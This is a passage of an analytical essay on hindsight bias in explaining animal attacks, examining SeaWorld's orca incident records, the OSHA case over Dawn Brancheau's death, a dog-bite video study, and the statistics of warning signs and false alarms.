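| All 100 incident reports count as attacks | 180 |
| Only a tenth of the sessions involved close contact, and all the injuries happened in those | 150 |
| The sign appears in 0.1 per cent of other sessions, not 1 per cent | 150 |

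If a sign already precedes nearly every attack, making it rarer on ordinary days improves its value as a warning far more than making it precede every attack. Investigators who want to know whether a sign was useful should therefore focus mainly on its false-alarm rate, which they can learn least about by reviewing a single death.

A trainer can also look for several behaviours at once. Suppose two signs each have the rates above and occur independently. Both would then appear before 81 per cent of attacks but in only 1 in 10,000 other sessions. About 1 in 17 joint appearances would precede an attack, which would make the pair a very good warning. But behaviours probably do not occur independently, because an excited orca is likely to show several. If the second sign appeared in half of the uneventful sessions that contained the first, only about 1 in 820 joint appearances would precede an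 attack. Intelligence analysts have the same problem, and *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor, allows for both independent and correlated signals.

Investigators looking back may also be tempted to treat a combination of behaviours as a warning sign. Mike Scarpuzzi, a SeaWorld vice-president in San Diego, investigated after an orca killed the trainer Alexis Martínez at Loro Parque. He testified that "commonplace and minor occurrences" had accumulated until the orca attacked, according to Outside's *OSHA Goes After SeaWorld, Part 2*. He may have been right, but SeaWorld's list of precursors has ten entries, which allow 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. If an investigator can pick whichever combination came before the death, the false-alarm rate has to include every combination that would have seemed equally telling, and some of those will occur in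 most long sessions.

### The 98 per cent claim

Tompkins offered his totals in support of a claim about prediction. He testified that operant conditioning allowed SeaWorld to predict its orcas' behaviour with more than 98 per cent accuracy, or, as he put it, "a tick away from being 100 percent". To reach 1.6 million sessions, he multiplied an average of 20 orcas by 10 sessions a day, 365 days a year and 22 years. He then compared the total with the 12 injuries. (The decision gives the period as 1998 to 2009, which is only 12 years. SeaWorld began writing incident reports in 1988, so the first date is probably a misprint.)

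Twelve injuries in 1.6 million sessions leave 99.999 per cent of sessions without one, not 98 per cent. "More than 98 per cent" is true, but it is an odd way to describe that figure. If orcas had surprised their trainers in 2 per cent of sessions, there would have been 32,000 surprises, or about four a day. Tompkins may have meant milder surprises, such as an orca ignoring a signal or doing the wrong trick. In that case 98 per cent might be a fair guess, but it would not be based on the injury count.

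A larger problem is that the method counts every session without an injury as a successful prediction. Someone who knew nothing about orcas could have predicted before each session that no one would get hurt and been right 99.999 per cent of the time, without predicting a single attack. When attacks are this rare, overall accuracy is almost no guide to whether anyone can predict them. The hit rate, meaning the share of attacks that were predicted, would have been more informative, but Tompkins's calculation does not include it.

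Welsch objected mainly to the data. A "session" could be a 20-minute show or the few moments it takes to move an orca into a back pool. The calculation did not separate waterwork from drywork, or touching an orca from standing five feet away. It counted only injuries, although many incident reports described close calls. It also relied on trainers to report their own incidents. Welsch concluded that Tompkins had arrived at his factors "through guesswork and averaging", and gave the figure no weight.

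These objections apply equally to the worked example, which uses the same totals, but they matter less there because the conclusion would hold even if the totals were far off. If nine in ten sessions involved no close contact, the sign would still appear about 150 times for each attack. SeaWorld needed accurate totals because it was using them to show that its trainers faced virtually no risk.

### What the incident reports leave out

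SeaWorld's 100 incident reports are a possible source of the missing rates. The company introduced them after a 1987 show in San Diego in which one orca landed on another and crushed the trainer riding it. Between 1988 and 2009, 12 of the reports recorded injuries to trainers, including one death on Welsch's main count. The rest recorded close calls and other occasions when an orca did not behave as expected.

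The collection is incomplete, and Tompkins admitted that "we missed a few". SeaWorld wrote no report on the man who died in Tilikum's tank in 1999, on the ground that nobody had seen what happened. Tompkins said the report on Brancheau's death was missing because it was not complete, according to Claims Journal (2011). The training manuals gave no procedure for deciding when to report an event, so the decision apparently rested with the trainer involved. That trainer could expect senior managers to criticise whatever the report described.

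Even a complete collection of reports would not give a false-alarm rate. If an orca avoids eye contact with its trainer, and the trainer notices but the session continues normally, that is a false alarm, and the trainer has nothing to report. The 88 reports without an injury record occasions when something had already gone wrong, so they are not false alarms. Dividing the 12 reports with an injury by all 100 gives the share of *reported incidents* that led to an injury, not the chance that a precursor leads to one, and that share depends heavily on what trainers chose to report.

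Each report covered the behaviour leading up to the event, so a reader could estimate the hit rate by counting how many mention, say, a change of pace. But the count would probably be too high, because the writers knew how the session had ended and the form asked them to look for what led up to it.

At the hearing, the closest thing to evidence about ordinary days was testimony from the Orlando curator, Kelly Flaherty Clark. She said that trainers with loose ponytails had worked close to Tilikum every day for 19 years and that he had never reached for one. If so, a ponytail had been near his mouth in thousands of uneventful sessions, so it was a very poor sign of an attack that day, whether or not he grabbed Brancheau's hair. She was defending her employer and relying on memory, which weakens her testimony. Welsch believed her on this point, but he also noted that SeaWorld had never surveyed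 its daily interactions. Such a survey would have had to include uneventful sessions.

Trainers would also have had to agree on what to count as a warning sign. Tompkins told the hearing that one trainer might see a sign of aggression where another did not, and that a precursor does not always lead to aggression. He meant this as a description of skilled judgment, but it also implies that a sign has no single false-alarm rate, because a nervous trainer will see it more often than a relaxed one.

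### Dog bites on video

Dogs bite people far more often than orcas do, and people film the bites, so researchers can watch what happened beforehand without relying on anyone's memory. For *Online videos indicate human and dog behaviour preceding dog bites* (2018), Owczarczak-Garstecka, Watkins and colleagues searched YouTube in English, Polish and French for terms such as "dog attack" and kept 143 videos. In 56 of these, the dog and the person were clearly visible from the start of the interaction until the bite. The researchers divided these 56 videos into three-second intervals and noted which behaviours from a list occurred in each.

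Several behaviours became more common as the bite approached. The share of dogs holding their ears in a non-neutral position began to rise about 34 seconds before the bite, and the share holding their bodies low about 27 seconds before. Stiffening and frowning increased from about 22 seconds, and snapping from about 16. People also stood over the dog more from about 35 seconds before the bite, and petted or restrained it more from about 21 seconds.

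Among other supposed warning signs, lip-licking and raised paws followed no clear pattern in the videos, and yawning was rare. Dog trainers often teach a "ladder of aggression", in which a dog progresses from mild signs such as lip-licking to growling and finally biting. Owczarczak-Garstecka and colleagues point out that dogs may have shown the milder signs on earlier occasions that were not filmed.

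The study's lead time of twenty seconds is long enough to take a hand off a dog. No comparable measurement exists for orcas. But only five of the videos lasted more than 35 seconds, so the proportions furthest from the bite, which are the baseline for the later rise, come from far fewer than 56 dogs.

The researchers could not calculate a false-alarm rate, because every video ended in a bite and they had no comparison videos of people petting dogs that did not bite. The earlier seconds of each video partly fill this gap by showing the same dog before it became tense, but they do not show how often dogs become tense and then relax. Suppose, for illustration, that a low posture precedes 60 per cent of bites. If it also appears in 5 per cent of harmless encounters, the likelihood ratio is 12, and an owner should take notice. If timid dogs hold themselves low in half of their harmless encounters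 with strangers, the ratio is 1.2, and the posture is almost worthless as a warning. The videos are equally consistent with either rate.

The advice about people's behaviour has a similar problem. Owczarczak-Garstecka and colleagues recommend that bite-prevention messages emphasise the risk of leaning over a dog. This advice is sensible and easy to follow, but they also describe petting as something owners do daily and habitually, and nearly all of it must end without a bite. They could not have calculated the risk from their YouTube videos, because users upload what they find interesting and the search terms selected for bites.

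The researchers were also exposed to hindsight bias. Whoever coded a video knew that it would end in a bite, and might have been quicker to see a stiff body or an awkward posture. The lead researcher coded all the videos twice, and her two codings agreed closely (a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Her coding was consistent, but she knew the outcome both times. An observer who did not know the purpose of the study checked a sample, but only for things such as the dog's size and the severity of the bite.

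The study gives some information about hit rate and lead time, but none about the other two quantities. An inquiry into a single attack has the same limitation, with one video instead of 56.

### Which animal, and when

A warning can be a forecast that an animal or a practice is dangerous, or that an attack is about to happen. People confuse the two when they say after a death that "the signs were there". There can be strong evidence that an animal or a practice is dangerous and almost none that an attack is about to happen.

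Tompkins's totals show how this happens. Twelve injuries in 22 years is about one every 22 months. If injuries continued at that average rate, independently of one another, the chance of at least one would be 42 per cent in a given year and 93 per cent in five years. A manager could therefore be almost certain that trainers would get hurt if the work went on unchanged, while a trainer could say only that the chance of an injury that afternoon was about 1 in 133,000.

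Despite their gaps, the incident reports are good evidence for the first kind of forecast, because a few serious incidents are enough to prove that a practice can injure people. The D.C. Circuit used them this way when it upheld Welsch's ruling. Judge Rogers wrote that the reports and SeaWorld's caution around Tilikum showed that the company had recognised the danger its orcas posed (KPBS, 2014). That conclusion did not require anyone to have foreseen the events of 24 February 2010.

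The reports are weaker evidence about particular animals. Welsch describes five of the injuries, and an orca in San Diego named Orkid caused three of them, in 1998, 2002 and 2006. Chance alone could produce a cluster like this. If 12 injuries had fallen at random among 20 orcas with equal exposure, at least one orca would have had three or more about 36 per cent of the time. Orkid may well have been more dangerous than the others. She rammed one trainer and pulled two others into or under the water, and SeaWorld stopped waterwork with her in 2006. But the count by itself would not justify treating the remaining orcas as safe.

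A later injury supports the forecast about the practice. In September 2024, an orca injured a SeaWorld employee in Orlando during a training exercise. The US Department of Labor (2025) announced that OSHA had cited the company again for letting employees work in close contact with the animal, and had proposed a fine of $16,550. Welsch's order did not cover training because it applied only to performances. Anyone who had read the earlier record could have expected another injury at some point, but could not have predicted from it that one would happen in September 2024.

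Pearl Harbor, which Wohlstetter studied, shows the same division between predicting that an attack will come and predicting when and where. By late November 1941, officials in Washington knew that a Japanese attack was coming and thought Southeast Asia the most likely target. In July 1995, a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal assessment by the US intelligence agencies, predicted terrorist attacks in the United States and named civil aviation, Wall Street and the White House among the points of vulnerability. The 9/11 Commission called it an excellent summary of the emerging danger. It was a good forecast of the general threat, but airports could not have learned from it which morning to be on guard.

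Some experts on animals make only the first kind of forecast and reject the second. After an orca attacked a trainer in San Diego in 2006, Jack Hanna, director emeritus of Columbus Zoo, said in Good Morning America's *When Animals Attack* (2006) that wild animals were "like a loaded gun" and could go off at any time. Tompkins held the opposite view, but neither he nor Hanna had false-alarm rates. The dog videos suggest that some animals change visibly in the seconds before they bite. It is safer to say that we don't know how well an experienced trainer can predict an orca's attack than to rule out prediction.

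### Acting on a false alarm

A sign with poor predictive value can still be worth acting on. In the worked example, the sign raises the chance of an attack about 90-fold, from 1 in 133,000 to about 1 in 1,500. If ending the session always prevented the attack, trainers would end about 1,480 sessions for each attack they prevented. That is worthwhile if an attack is more than 1,480 times as bad as a shortened session, and many people would accept that trade-off when an attack could be fatal. The sign would justify a minor precaution even though the attack would still be far from obvious beforehand.

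The calculation assumes that stopping a session has few drawbacks. At SeaWorld, a trainer who stopped could face criticism. In June 1999, an orca in San Diego ignored a trainer's signals during a show, circled the pool rapidly and tried to seize his hands and feet. He got out, and his colleague ended the show. Scarpuzzi wrote afterwards that the show "did not need to be cut short", and that ending it had drawn attention to the orca's behaviour and given the whale control of the show. He reminded staff to use every available resource before cancelling. If managers criticised ending a show after an orca had tried to grab someone, a trainer who stopped because an orca had looked away had little reason to expect their approval.

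Scarpuzzi's point about control had some merit. SeaWorld's trainers ignored unwanted behaviour to avoid rewarding it. If a trainer ended the session every time an orca slapped its tail, the animal might learn to slap its tail to end sessions. Tail slaps would then become more common, and the false-alarm rate would rise.

False alarms also make people less wary. According to History News Network's account of Wohlstetter's argument, earlier signs of a Japanese attack that came to nothing had lowered America's guard by December 1941. A trainer in the worked example would be affected in a similar way. If she worked 1,000 sessions a year, she would see the sign about ten times a year, and it would precede an attack about once in 150 years. Over her career, she would reasonably conclude that it was harmless. An investigator who had seen only the fatal session would find it hard to understand why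 she carried on.

A trainer can also wait for more evidence. The intelligence analyst in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* faces a similar choice between raising the alarm and waiting. Waiting reduces false alarms but leaves less time to respond, and an orca trainer may have only seconds. A smaller response may therefore be better than either stopping or continuing. Moving back from the edge for a minute has almost no downside if the alarm is false, so a much weaker sign is enough to justify it.

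Protected contact takes this reasoning further. It restricts handlers in every session, even on uneventful days, but their safety no longer depends on reading the animal correctly. Wohlstetter concluded from Pearl Harbor that certainty was unattainable and that "our plans must work without it". The restrictions had some drawbacks at SeaWorld. Christopher Dold, the company's head of veterinary services, testified that if trainers had been swimming regularly with Kalina, an orca that died suddenly in 2010, they might have noticed earlier that something was wrong with her. Under cross-examination, he agreed that the company was "undoubtedly" caring for its orcas adequately under the new restrictions. The shows continued, and Welsch found no evidence that keeping trainers out of reach had hurt the company's profits.

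## A known hazard and an unpredicted attack

Protected contact keeps a trainer safe even from an attack that nobody sees coming. The main question in the government's case against SeaWorld was whether the law already required something like it before Dawn Brancheau died. In August 2010, OSHA cited SeaWorld for a wilful violation, and its regional administrator, Cindy Coe, said that the company had "recognized the inherent risk" of letting trainers interact with dangerous animals (OSHA, 2010). SeaWorld contested the citation and denied that it had exposed Brancheau to a recognised hazard, the legal term for a danger that the employer or its industry already knew about.

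### SeaWorld's argument

SeaWorld's lawyers did not present their defence as a single chain of reasoning. From the testimony and briefs that Judge Ken Welsch described in his 2012 decision for the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, it runs roughly like this:

1. Tilikum gave no precursor before he seized Brancheau, and she followed every protocol.
2. If an orca gives no precursor, nobody can predict what it is about to do.
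3. An employer has to protect its staff only from dangers that it can anticipate.
4. Lying beside Tilikum was therefore not a recognised hazard.

The first premise came from SeaWorld's employees. The third came from *Megawest Financial*, a 1995 case about violence by tenants against the managers of an apartment complex. The judge threw out the government's citation because employers had to reduce only hazards they could anticipate, and nobody could predict which angry tenant would become violent. SeaWorld's lawyers argued that the government should have to meet a higher standard of proof because animals, like people, cannot always be controlled.

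The company also argued almost the opposite, that operant conditioning let it predict its orcas' behaviour more than 98 per cent of the time. Welsch thought the two positions conflicted. Both can be true if orcas are predictable in nearly every session and nobody can foresee the exceptions. On that view, SeaWorld had predicted all it could, and any attack that still happened was bad luck. Its brief described the remaining risk as "so minimal as to be improbable" when trainers followed the protocols.

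Even in this form, the conclusion does not follow. The first two premises are about an event, the attack on 24 February 2010, but the law asks about a practice, which was working within reach of an orca. A simpler citation in the same case shows the difference. Two stairways on a stage at SeaWorld's stadium had no railing on one side, and trainers carried 30-pound buckets of fish up and down them, above a drop of ten feet. Welsch upheld that citation without asking whether anyone could have predicted a fall. (A specific rule covers stair railings, so the government did not have to prove that SeaWorld's industry recognised the danger.)

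### Why distance was the answer

Welsch pointed out that *Megawest* had no force as precedent and involved different facts. In *Megawest*, tenants turned up unannounced. SeaWorld kept its orcas in pools, controlled who went near them and knew in advance when its trainers would, and the trainers always initiated the contact. SeaWorld could keep people out of an orca's reach even though it could not control the animal's behavior.

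Unpredictability was part of the hazard. David Duffus, the government's expert, said that Tilikum could not seize somebody standing five to eight feet away. A trainer at that distance doesn't need to know whether the orca is calm or about to lunge. SeaWorld's method required a trainer to recognise a precursor to an attack and choose the right response within seconds. Welsch also objected to this method on legal grounds, quoting an earlier ruling that an employer cannot rely on its employees to determine whether their working conditions are unsafe.

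His reasoning holds whether Tilikum gave a precursor that a highly experienced trainer and her spotter missed or gave none at all, because distance would have kept Brancheau out of the pool in both cases. It does not depend on Tilikum's motive either. SeaWorld's managers declined to call the killing aggressive, while Duffus compared it to the way wild orcas hunt seals. Welsch remarked that the classification might be irrelevant, because any unpredictable act by an orca could kill a trainer beside it.

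In 2014, two of the three judges on the D.C. Circuit panel upheld the decision. They asked only whether a reasonable mind could accept the evidence as adequate, so they did not need to agree with every finding. They also explained that the general duty clause covers only preventable hazards, so the ruling did not make employers liable for every accident. This hazard was preventable because SeaWorld controlled its trainers' access to the orcas.

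The majority added that SeaWorld's incident reports described several cases in which orcas had shown no immediate warning signs of aggression or had ignored emergency signals. If so, the company had evidence before 2010 that an attack could come without warning. The judges included Brancheau's death among these reports, which must be a mistake, since SeaWorld never wrote a report on it. They did not say how many of the other reports described such cases.

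### Tilikum's history and his rules

Tilikum was caught in the wild and was about 11 when he arrived in Orlando in 1992. The year before, at Sealand of the Pacific in Victoria, British Columbia, a 20-year-old part-time trainer named Keltie Byrne had slipped and fallen into the pen he shared with two other orcas. Duffus, who served on the coroner's jury, reported that witnesses were unsure which orca first pulled her from the edge, but that Tilikum then took control and repeatedly held her under. Staff tried recall signals, life rings and boat hooks. It took an hour and three-quarters to recover her body.

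SeaWorld knew this when it bought him. Its manual for working with orcas applied to all of them except Tilikum, who had his own nine-page section. Trainers did no waterwork with him in shows, and only a dedicated team of the most experienced trainers worked with him. Guests and other staff had to stay five feet behind the pool wall or three feet from his head.

Every new employee at the stadium also heard what staff called the "Tili Talk". Lynne Schaber, a senior trainer, testified that a manager told newcomers about the human deaths that had involved Tilikum and warned that "if you found yourself in the pool with Tilikum, you might not survive". Newcomers also learned that Tilikum did not return objects quickly, and staff understood that "objects" included people. SeaWorld tried to train him out of this habit by raising the floor of a pool until he could not swim, putting someone in the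 water and rehearsing calling him away. The company never considered this training complete.

Welsch and the D.C. Circuit majority took these precautions as proof that SeaWorld recognised the hazard. SeaWorld took them as proof that it had the hazard under control. Both readings are possible, and how strong the judges' reading is depends on the hazard. The rules are overwhelming evidence that SeaWorld thought it deadly to be *in the water* with Tilikum. They are weaker evidence about the slideout, where the company evidently believed that having only a few inches of water and an experienced trainer made the danger manageable.

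An orca in San Diego pulled a trainer into the pool in 2002, and the majority noted that trainers had fallen or been pulled in on numerous occasions and that orcas had lunged at them out of the water. SeaWorld therefore had reason to know that a trainer at the edge could quickly end up in the pool. Given what it told its staff about the pool, that was reason enough to keep Brancheau off the slideout.

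Treating a park's precautions as proof that it knew of a hazard could discourage the careful paperwork that makes a workplace safer, because a park that wrote nothing down about a dangerous animal would leave a regulator with less evidence. The law partly guards against this by also accepting proof that the industry recognised the hazard, and a park could hardly claim not to know that one of its orcas had been involved in a death.

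### What the managers wrote

Welsch also quoted 14 comments that SeaWorld managers had written on incident reports between 1995 and 2009 and circulated among the parks. One manager wrote in 2002 that the orcas "should never be viewed as routine, nor predictable". Another wrote in 2004, after an orca in Texas injured a trainer during a show, that he could not recall any orca responding to a hand slap or other distraction in that kind of incident. In a 1997 comment, a manager called waterwork unsafe with any orca that did not respond consistently to recall signals. In the latest comment, dated 24 December 2009, the day the trainer Alexis Martínez died in Tenerife, a manager asked whether SeaWorld should limit waterwork with adolescent males. Welsch concluded that no reasonable person who read the comments could think SeaWorld was unaware of the hazard.

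The managers wrote these comments before Brancheau died, so her death cannot have influenced what they wrote, but it could have influenced which comments were selected. Welsch called the 14 comments "just a sampling", and the full set must be much larger, because several managers could comment on each of about 100 reports. Somebody looking for evidence of a known danger chose the alarming ones after her death. A judge reads them in a few minutes, while a manager at the time saw about one a year, among other work.

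Read as a group, they are also less damning than Welsch's conclusion suggests. At least six concern trainers who were in the water, which Brancheau was not, by SeaWorld's definition. Several blame trainers for becoming "too comfortable", which implies that a more careful trainer would have been safe. Only one names Tilikum, and it is reassuring. Its author wrote in 2007 that, given time under "protective contact", orcas like him could change and "become less of a safety issue". (SeaWorld cannot have meant quite what protected contact means here, since trainers were still touching him.)

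A few documents are enough to prove that people in authority knew that orcas sometimes attacked trainers and that the recall signals often failed. That knowledge is sufficient for the law, though it falls short of a prediction. Because the documents are a selected sample, they can't show how worried SeaWorld's managers usually were or whether any of them expected a death.

The hazard was already known in the late 1980s, when the Los Angeles Times article *Sea World Expected to Permit Trainers in Whale Tanks Again* reported that the company had kept trainers out of the water after disclosing 14 accidents at its San Diego park, some with severe injuries. Sea World's owners had fired the park's president and its chief trainer. Trainers went back into the water under new procedures.

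### Kasatka

The record of Kasatka, a female orca in San Diego, shows how SeaWorld dealt with a warning about a particular animal. During a show in June 1999, she came up between trainer Ken Peters and the stage and tried to seize his hands and feet. He put his hands on her jaws to stay out of her mouth, and she lifted him about two feet out of the water before a colleague pulled him onto the stage. Mike Scarpuzzi thought the show need not have been cut short.

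SeaWorld continued to let trainers swim with Kasatka. On 29 November 2006, again during a show, she seized Peters by the foot and took him to the bottom for just over a minute. Staff slapped the water, sounded the emergency recall and put out a net. She let go briefly, moved beneath him and took his foot again. The episode lasted about eight minutes according to Welsch and about ten according to the D.C. Circuit. When she let him surface, Peters patted her calmly while he gulped for air. She chased him to the edge of the pool, and he escaped with a broken bone and puncture wounds in both feet.

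*State Water Agency Suspends Dives While February Deaths Investigated* (Thompson, 2007), a trade report from March 2007, mentions a similar incident at the park two weeks before the attack. This was probably when another orca, Orkid, pulled the trainer Brian Rokeach under in the same month as the attack. SeaWorld then stopped waterwork with both orcas.

The 1999 and 2006 incidents involved the same orca, trainer and target. The first was about as strong as evidence gets, short of an injury, that Kasatka was dangerous to swim with, but it was almost useless for predicting when she would attack. Nearly seven and a half years passed between the two. SeaWorld's Chuck Tompkins assumed ten sessions a day for each orca, and at that rate Kasatka had about 27,000 sessions in between, although only some would have been in the water and only some with Peters.

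SeaWorld could have acted on the 1999 incident without knowing when the next would happen. However, a substantial portion of its orcas had at least one incident on file, so if it had consistently barred orcas from waterwork after a single bad session, it would have lost much of its show. That may be a reason to think the show was too dangerous, but it also explains why managers who saw several such reports a year treated this one as a lesson in how to handle the animal.

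### A warning and its withdrawal

California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, investigated the 2006 attack and found no related violations of state rules. Its inspector still wrote an "information memorandum", in which she credited SeaWorld with well-trained staff but concluded that, short of ending all water interactions, "there is no guarantee" that an orca would not attack an employee in the pool. In a separate summary, she wrote that it was only a "matter of time" before an orca killed a SeaWorld trainer, according to the trade publication Cal-OSHA Reporter.

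Within weeks, the agency withdrew both documents. SeaWorld had objected that the state had no business calling a death inevitable, as Claims Journal reported in March 2010. According to Business Insurance's *California dismisses safety citations against SeaWorld* (2016), Cal/OSHA decided it had broken its own procedures by issuing the memorandum. It also said the narrative contained "clearly inappropriate" opinions and had required expertise in animal behaviour that the agency lacked, and it expressed regret to SeaWorld. The accounts that quote the "matter of time" remark were written after Brancheau's death, but Thompson's report confirms that the agency retracted two documents in March 2007.

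The withdrawal matters to the federal case because SeaWorld argued that it had lacked fair notice. California had investigated a near-drowning and cited nobody, so the company said it could not have known that the law forbade close contact. Welsch and the D.C. Circuit majority both replied by quoting the memorandum's warning, which the majority dated 28 February 2007. The memorandum is almost certainly the document that Cal/OSHA withdrew days later, but neither opinion mentions the withdrawal. SeaWorld had just received an official expression of regret, so it could reasonably have thought that the regulator no longer stood by its warning.

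The memorandum is weaker evidence than either opinion makes it appear, but the omission does not undo the ruling. Both opinions gave other answers, chiefly that a California agency's decision could not bind federal regulators in Florida. The company also had its own reports on the 2006 attack and on Martínez's death.

Within three years of the inspector's summary, an orca that belonged to SeaWorld killed Martínez, and Tilikum killed Brancheau two months later. These deaths do not prove that she had unusual foresight. Neither happened in San Diego or involved Kasatka, and her forecast that a death was "a matter of time" had no deadline, so it could hardly ever be proved wrong. The agency's complaint about expertise was only half right. The injury record was enough to show that trainers who swam with orcas would go on getting hurt, even without an understanding of the orca's mind. Predicting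 that one of the injuries would be fatal took more judgment, because at that point no orca had killed a trainer at a SeaWorld park.

Much later, in a case about a kitchen worker who burned a hand in 2014, a California judge found that the same inspector was biased against SeaWorld. He relied on critical posts on her Twitter account and on her evasive testimony. He thought it more likely than not that her resentment came partly from the withdrawal of her summary. That finding makes her later work less credible, but resentment over the withdrawal cannot explain what she wrote before it.

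At the time, the Los Angeles Times editorial *Save the whale guy* treated her conclusion as too obvious to be worth stating. Commenting on the 2007 investigation, it asked whether anyone needed a government agency to point out that a several-ton predator with "killer" in its name could be dangerous. It counted a dozen or so attacks at marine parks in 35 years and considered that relatively few. The editorial, written before any SeaWorld trainer had been killed in an attack, recognised the danger and judged it acceptable, as SeaWorld had.

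### The ruling without the death

A direct way to test the ruling for hindsight bias is to ask whether the government could still prove the four elements of a violation without Brancheau's death in the record.

| Element | What Welsch mainly relied on | What is left without her death |
|---|---|---|
| Close contact was a hazard | Her death | The deaths of 1991 and 2009, and Peters's near-drowning |
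| SeaWorld or its industry recognised the hazard | The earlier deaths, Tilikum's rules, the manuals and the managers' comments | All of it |
| The hazard was likely to cause death or serious harm | Her death | The deaths of 1991 and 2009, and Peters's injuries |
| A feasible remedy existed | Distance and barriers, which SeaWorld adopted after her death | The glass panel and five-foot distance that already protected new trainers from Tilikum |

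The first and third elements hold up despite Welsch's shortcut, but the shortcut hides an ambiguity in the third. If "likely" means that a typical session would probably end in serious injury, one death among many thousands of sessions falls far short of showing that. If it means that an attack, once it happened, would probably be serious, a single death in the jaws of a six-ton animal is persuasive evidence. The D.C. Circuit's test also accepts a hazard that "actually caused" death, which avoids the problem. SeaWorld did not contest either element on appeal.

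Hindsight did more harm at a step that the table leaves out. SeaWorld claimed that its training already materially reduced the danger, and the government had to show that this was inadequate. Welsch answered that two orcas trained under the programme had killed two trainers two months apart, so it could not have reduced the hazard significantly. This doesn't follow, because a programme could cut attacks by nine-tenths and still have two deaths close together. Duffus, the government's expert, said that the training worked, but not all the time. Welsch would have had a stronger argument if he had compared the programme with the alternative. Conditioning left some risk to a trainer beside the pool, and keeping trainers at a distance would have removed nearly all of it with little effect on the shows.

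The judge assessed SeaWorld's blame without being swayed by the outcome. A wilful violation requires intentional disregard of the law or plain indifference to employees' safety, and he found neither. No specific rule covered orcas, and SeaWorld gave its trainers years of supervised preparation, monthly emergency drills and four fitness tests a year. He called it "a safety-conscious employer", reduced the violation from wilful to serious and cut the proposed fine from $70,000 to $7,000. SeaWorld had known about the danger and taken it seriously, but had chosen a safeguard that depended on trainers reading the animal's behaviour.

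### Kavanaugh's dissent

The third judge on the D.C. Circuit panel, Brett Kavanaugh, dissented but did not dispute that the work was dangerous. He wrote that people choose to take part in football, bull riding, boxing and tiger taming knowing that they may get hurt, and sometimes because of that risk. For many of them, he wrote, facing a known physical risk is among the greatest forms of personal achievement. He asked when society should "paternalistically" protect such people from themselves, and above all who should decide. He thought the decision belonged to Congress, the state legislatures, state regulators and the courts that hear injury claims, not to the Department of Labor under a general clause written in 1970.

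Kavanaugh gave three legal grounds. The most important came from *Pelron*, a 1986 case in which the government had cited a chemical manufacturer after an explosion. The judge who first heard the case had defined the hazard as the possible accumulation of a dangerous chemical, which the plant could never rule out. The Commission threw out the citation because an employer cannot remove the risks inherent in its normal activities. Kavanaugh argued that close contact with orcas was as normal at SeaWorld as tackling is in football. A builder can make construction safer and still deliver the same building, but in a show "the product is the production", so changing how people perform it changes what the audience has paid for.

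His other grounds followed from this. The department said it would never ban tackling in the National Football League or limit speed in stock car racing, but he saw no principled difference between those sports and SeaWorld. He also doubted that Congress had silently given the department power over sport and entertainment.

The majority replied that *Pelron* exempts only hazards that an employer cannot prevent, and that SeaWorld had not raised the football comparison before the Commission. They also rejected SeaWorld's argument that its trainers had formally accepted the risk, reasoning that Congress placed the duty of safety on the employer and that an employee's consent does not reduce it.

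Much of the disagreement depends on how one describes SeaWorld's product. Keeping trainers at a distance abolished the product if it was the spectacle of people touching and riding orcas, but not if it was simply a show with orcas, which the company had kept performing without waterwork since the day Brancheau died. Welsch himself said, in a 2013 SeaWorld decision that Kavanaugh quoted, that the company's business model had rested on close contact. But SeaWorld told the D.C. Circuit that it did not depend on the public thinking its trainers were in danger, and it never claimed that the restrictions had reduced its profits. The majority had the better argument on this point given the record before them, but the company might have made a stronger case had it been willing to say that danger was part of the attraction.

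The argument from consent depends on what the trainers knew. SeaWorld had them sign a statement that the job carried "inherent risks" and that they would speak up if they could not take "the calculated risks". Welsch's decision mentions only one calculation, by Tompkins, and Welsch rejected it. Trainers certainly knew that being in the pool with Tilikum could kill them. It is much less clear that they understood the slideout was nearly as dangerous, because SeaWorld had set knee-deep water as the limit of safe work. SeaWorld decided in August 2014 not to appeal further, according to KPBS.

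### Warnings that came to nothing

Kavanaugh preferred to leave such risks to bodies such as state regulators, but regulators can also receive a written warning and do little about it. In February 2009, a 200-pound pet chimpanzee named Travis mauled Charla Nash in Stamford, Connecticut, after his owner, Sandra Herold, asked her to help get him back indoors. Nash lost her hands and much of her face. In October 2008, a biologist in the state's Department of Environmental Protection had written to her superiors that Travis was very strong and could seriously hurt someone if he felt threatened or a person entered his territory. She called the situation "an accident waiting to happen". The department left him with Herold, who had raised him from infancy.

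Her memo is better evidence of foresight than the California summary. She identified one animal and roughly the circumstances in which he might attack, and he attacked four months later. Like the record on Kasatka, the memo was a forecast about an animal, not a particular day, but it justified removing him or confining him properly.

Connecticut is immune from most lawsuits unless it consents, so Nash sought permission to sue the state for $150 million. The state's claims commissioner refused in 2013, saying that the law on keeping primates created a duty to the public in general and not to any individual. Legislators declined to overrule him the following year. The state's liability therefore depended on whom it owed a duty to, and no court tested how much the department should have understood from the memo.

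Measuring how well such a memo predicts an attack would require every similar memo about an exotic pet, including those about animals that never hurt anyone. Nobody seems to have collected them, and journalists found this one because of the attack.

SeaWorld's parks produced about 100 reports between 1988 and 2009, or four or five a year, and no trainer died until the end of that period. If the reports were spread evenly, anyone who predicted after each one that an orca would kill a trainer within a year would have been wrong about 95 times. The Commission needed the reports only as evidence that the work was dangerous.

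Better evidence about Tilikum himself may exist. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Secretary's Pre-Hearing Exchange* (2011) lists the government's exhibits for the hearing, including about 60 pages of monthly summaries on Tilikum, a 42-page training record and video of shows from the day of the attack and the day before. Welsch's decision does not discuss the monthly summaries or the training record. If the trainers recorded enough detail, someone could count how often Tilikum pulled away, avoided eye contact or changed pace on days when nobody got hurt. The government also hoped to find a former trainer who had worked at the stadium until about January 2010 and had expressed concerns about working near him. If she voiced those concerns before she left, they were a warning that his attack on Brancheau could not have influenced.

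## How the story of an attack is assembled afterwards

The trainers who wrote monthly summaries on the orca Tilikum did not know which month would turn out to matter. People who explain a death afterwards have that knowledge when they reduce a long, mostly dull record to a short account that leads up to the death. The account can be false even if they work honestly and include only true facts.

### From a record to a story

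The way an encounter ends influences which details people include in their account. A session with an orca may contain dozens of signals and responses, but a written account mentions only a few. Students in Fischhoff's study rated the same fact as more or less relevant depending on which ending they had read. Someone writing up a death also has to judge how relevant each detail is.

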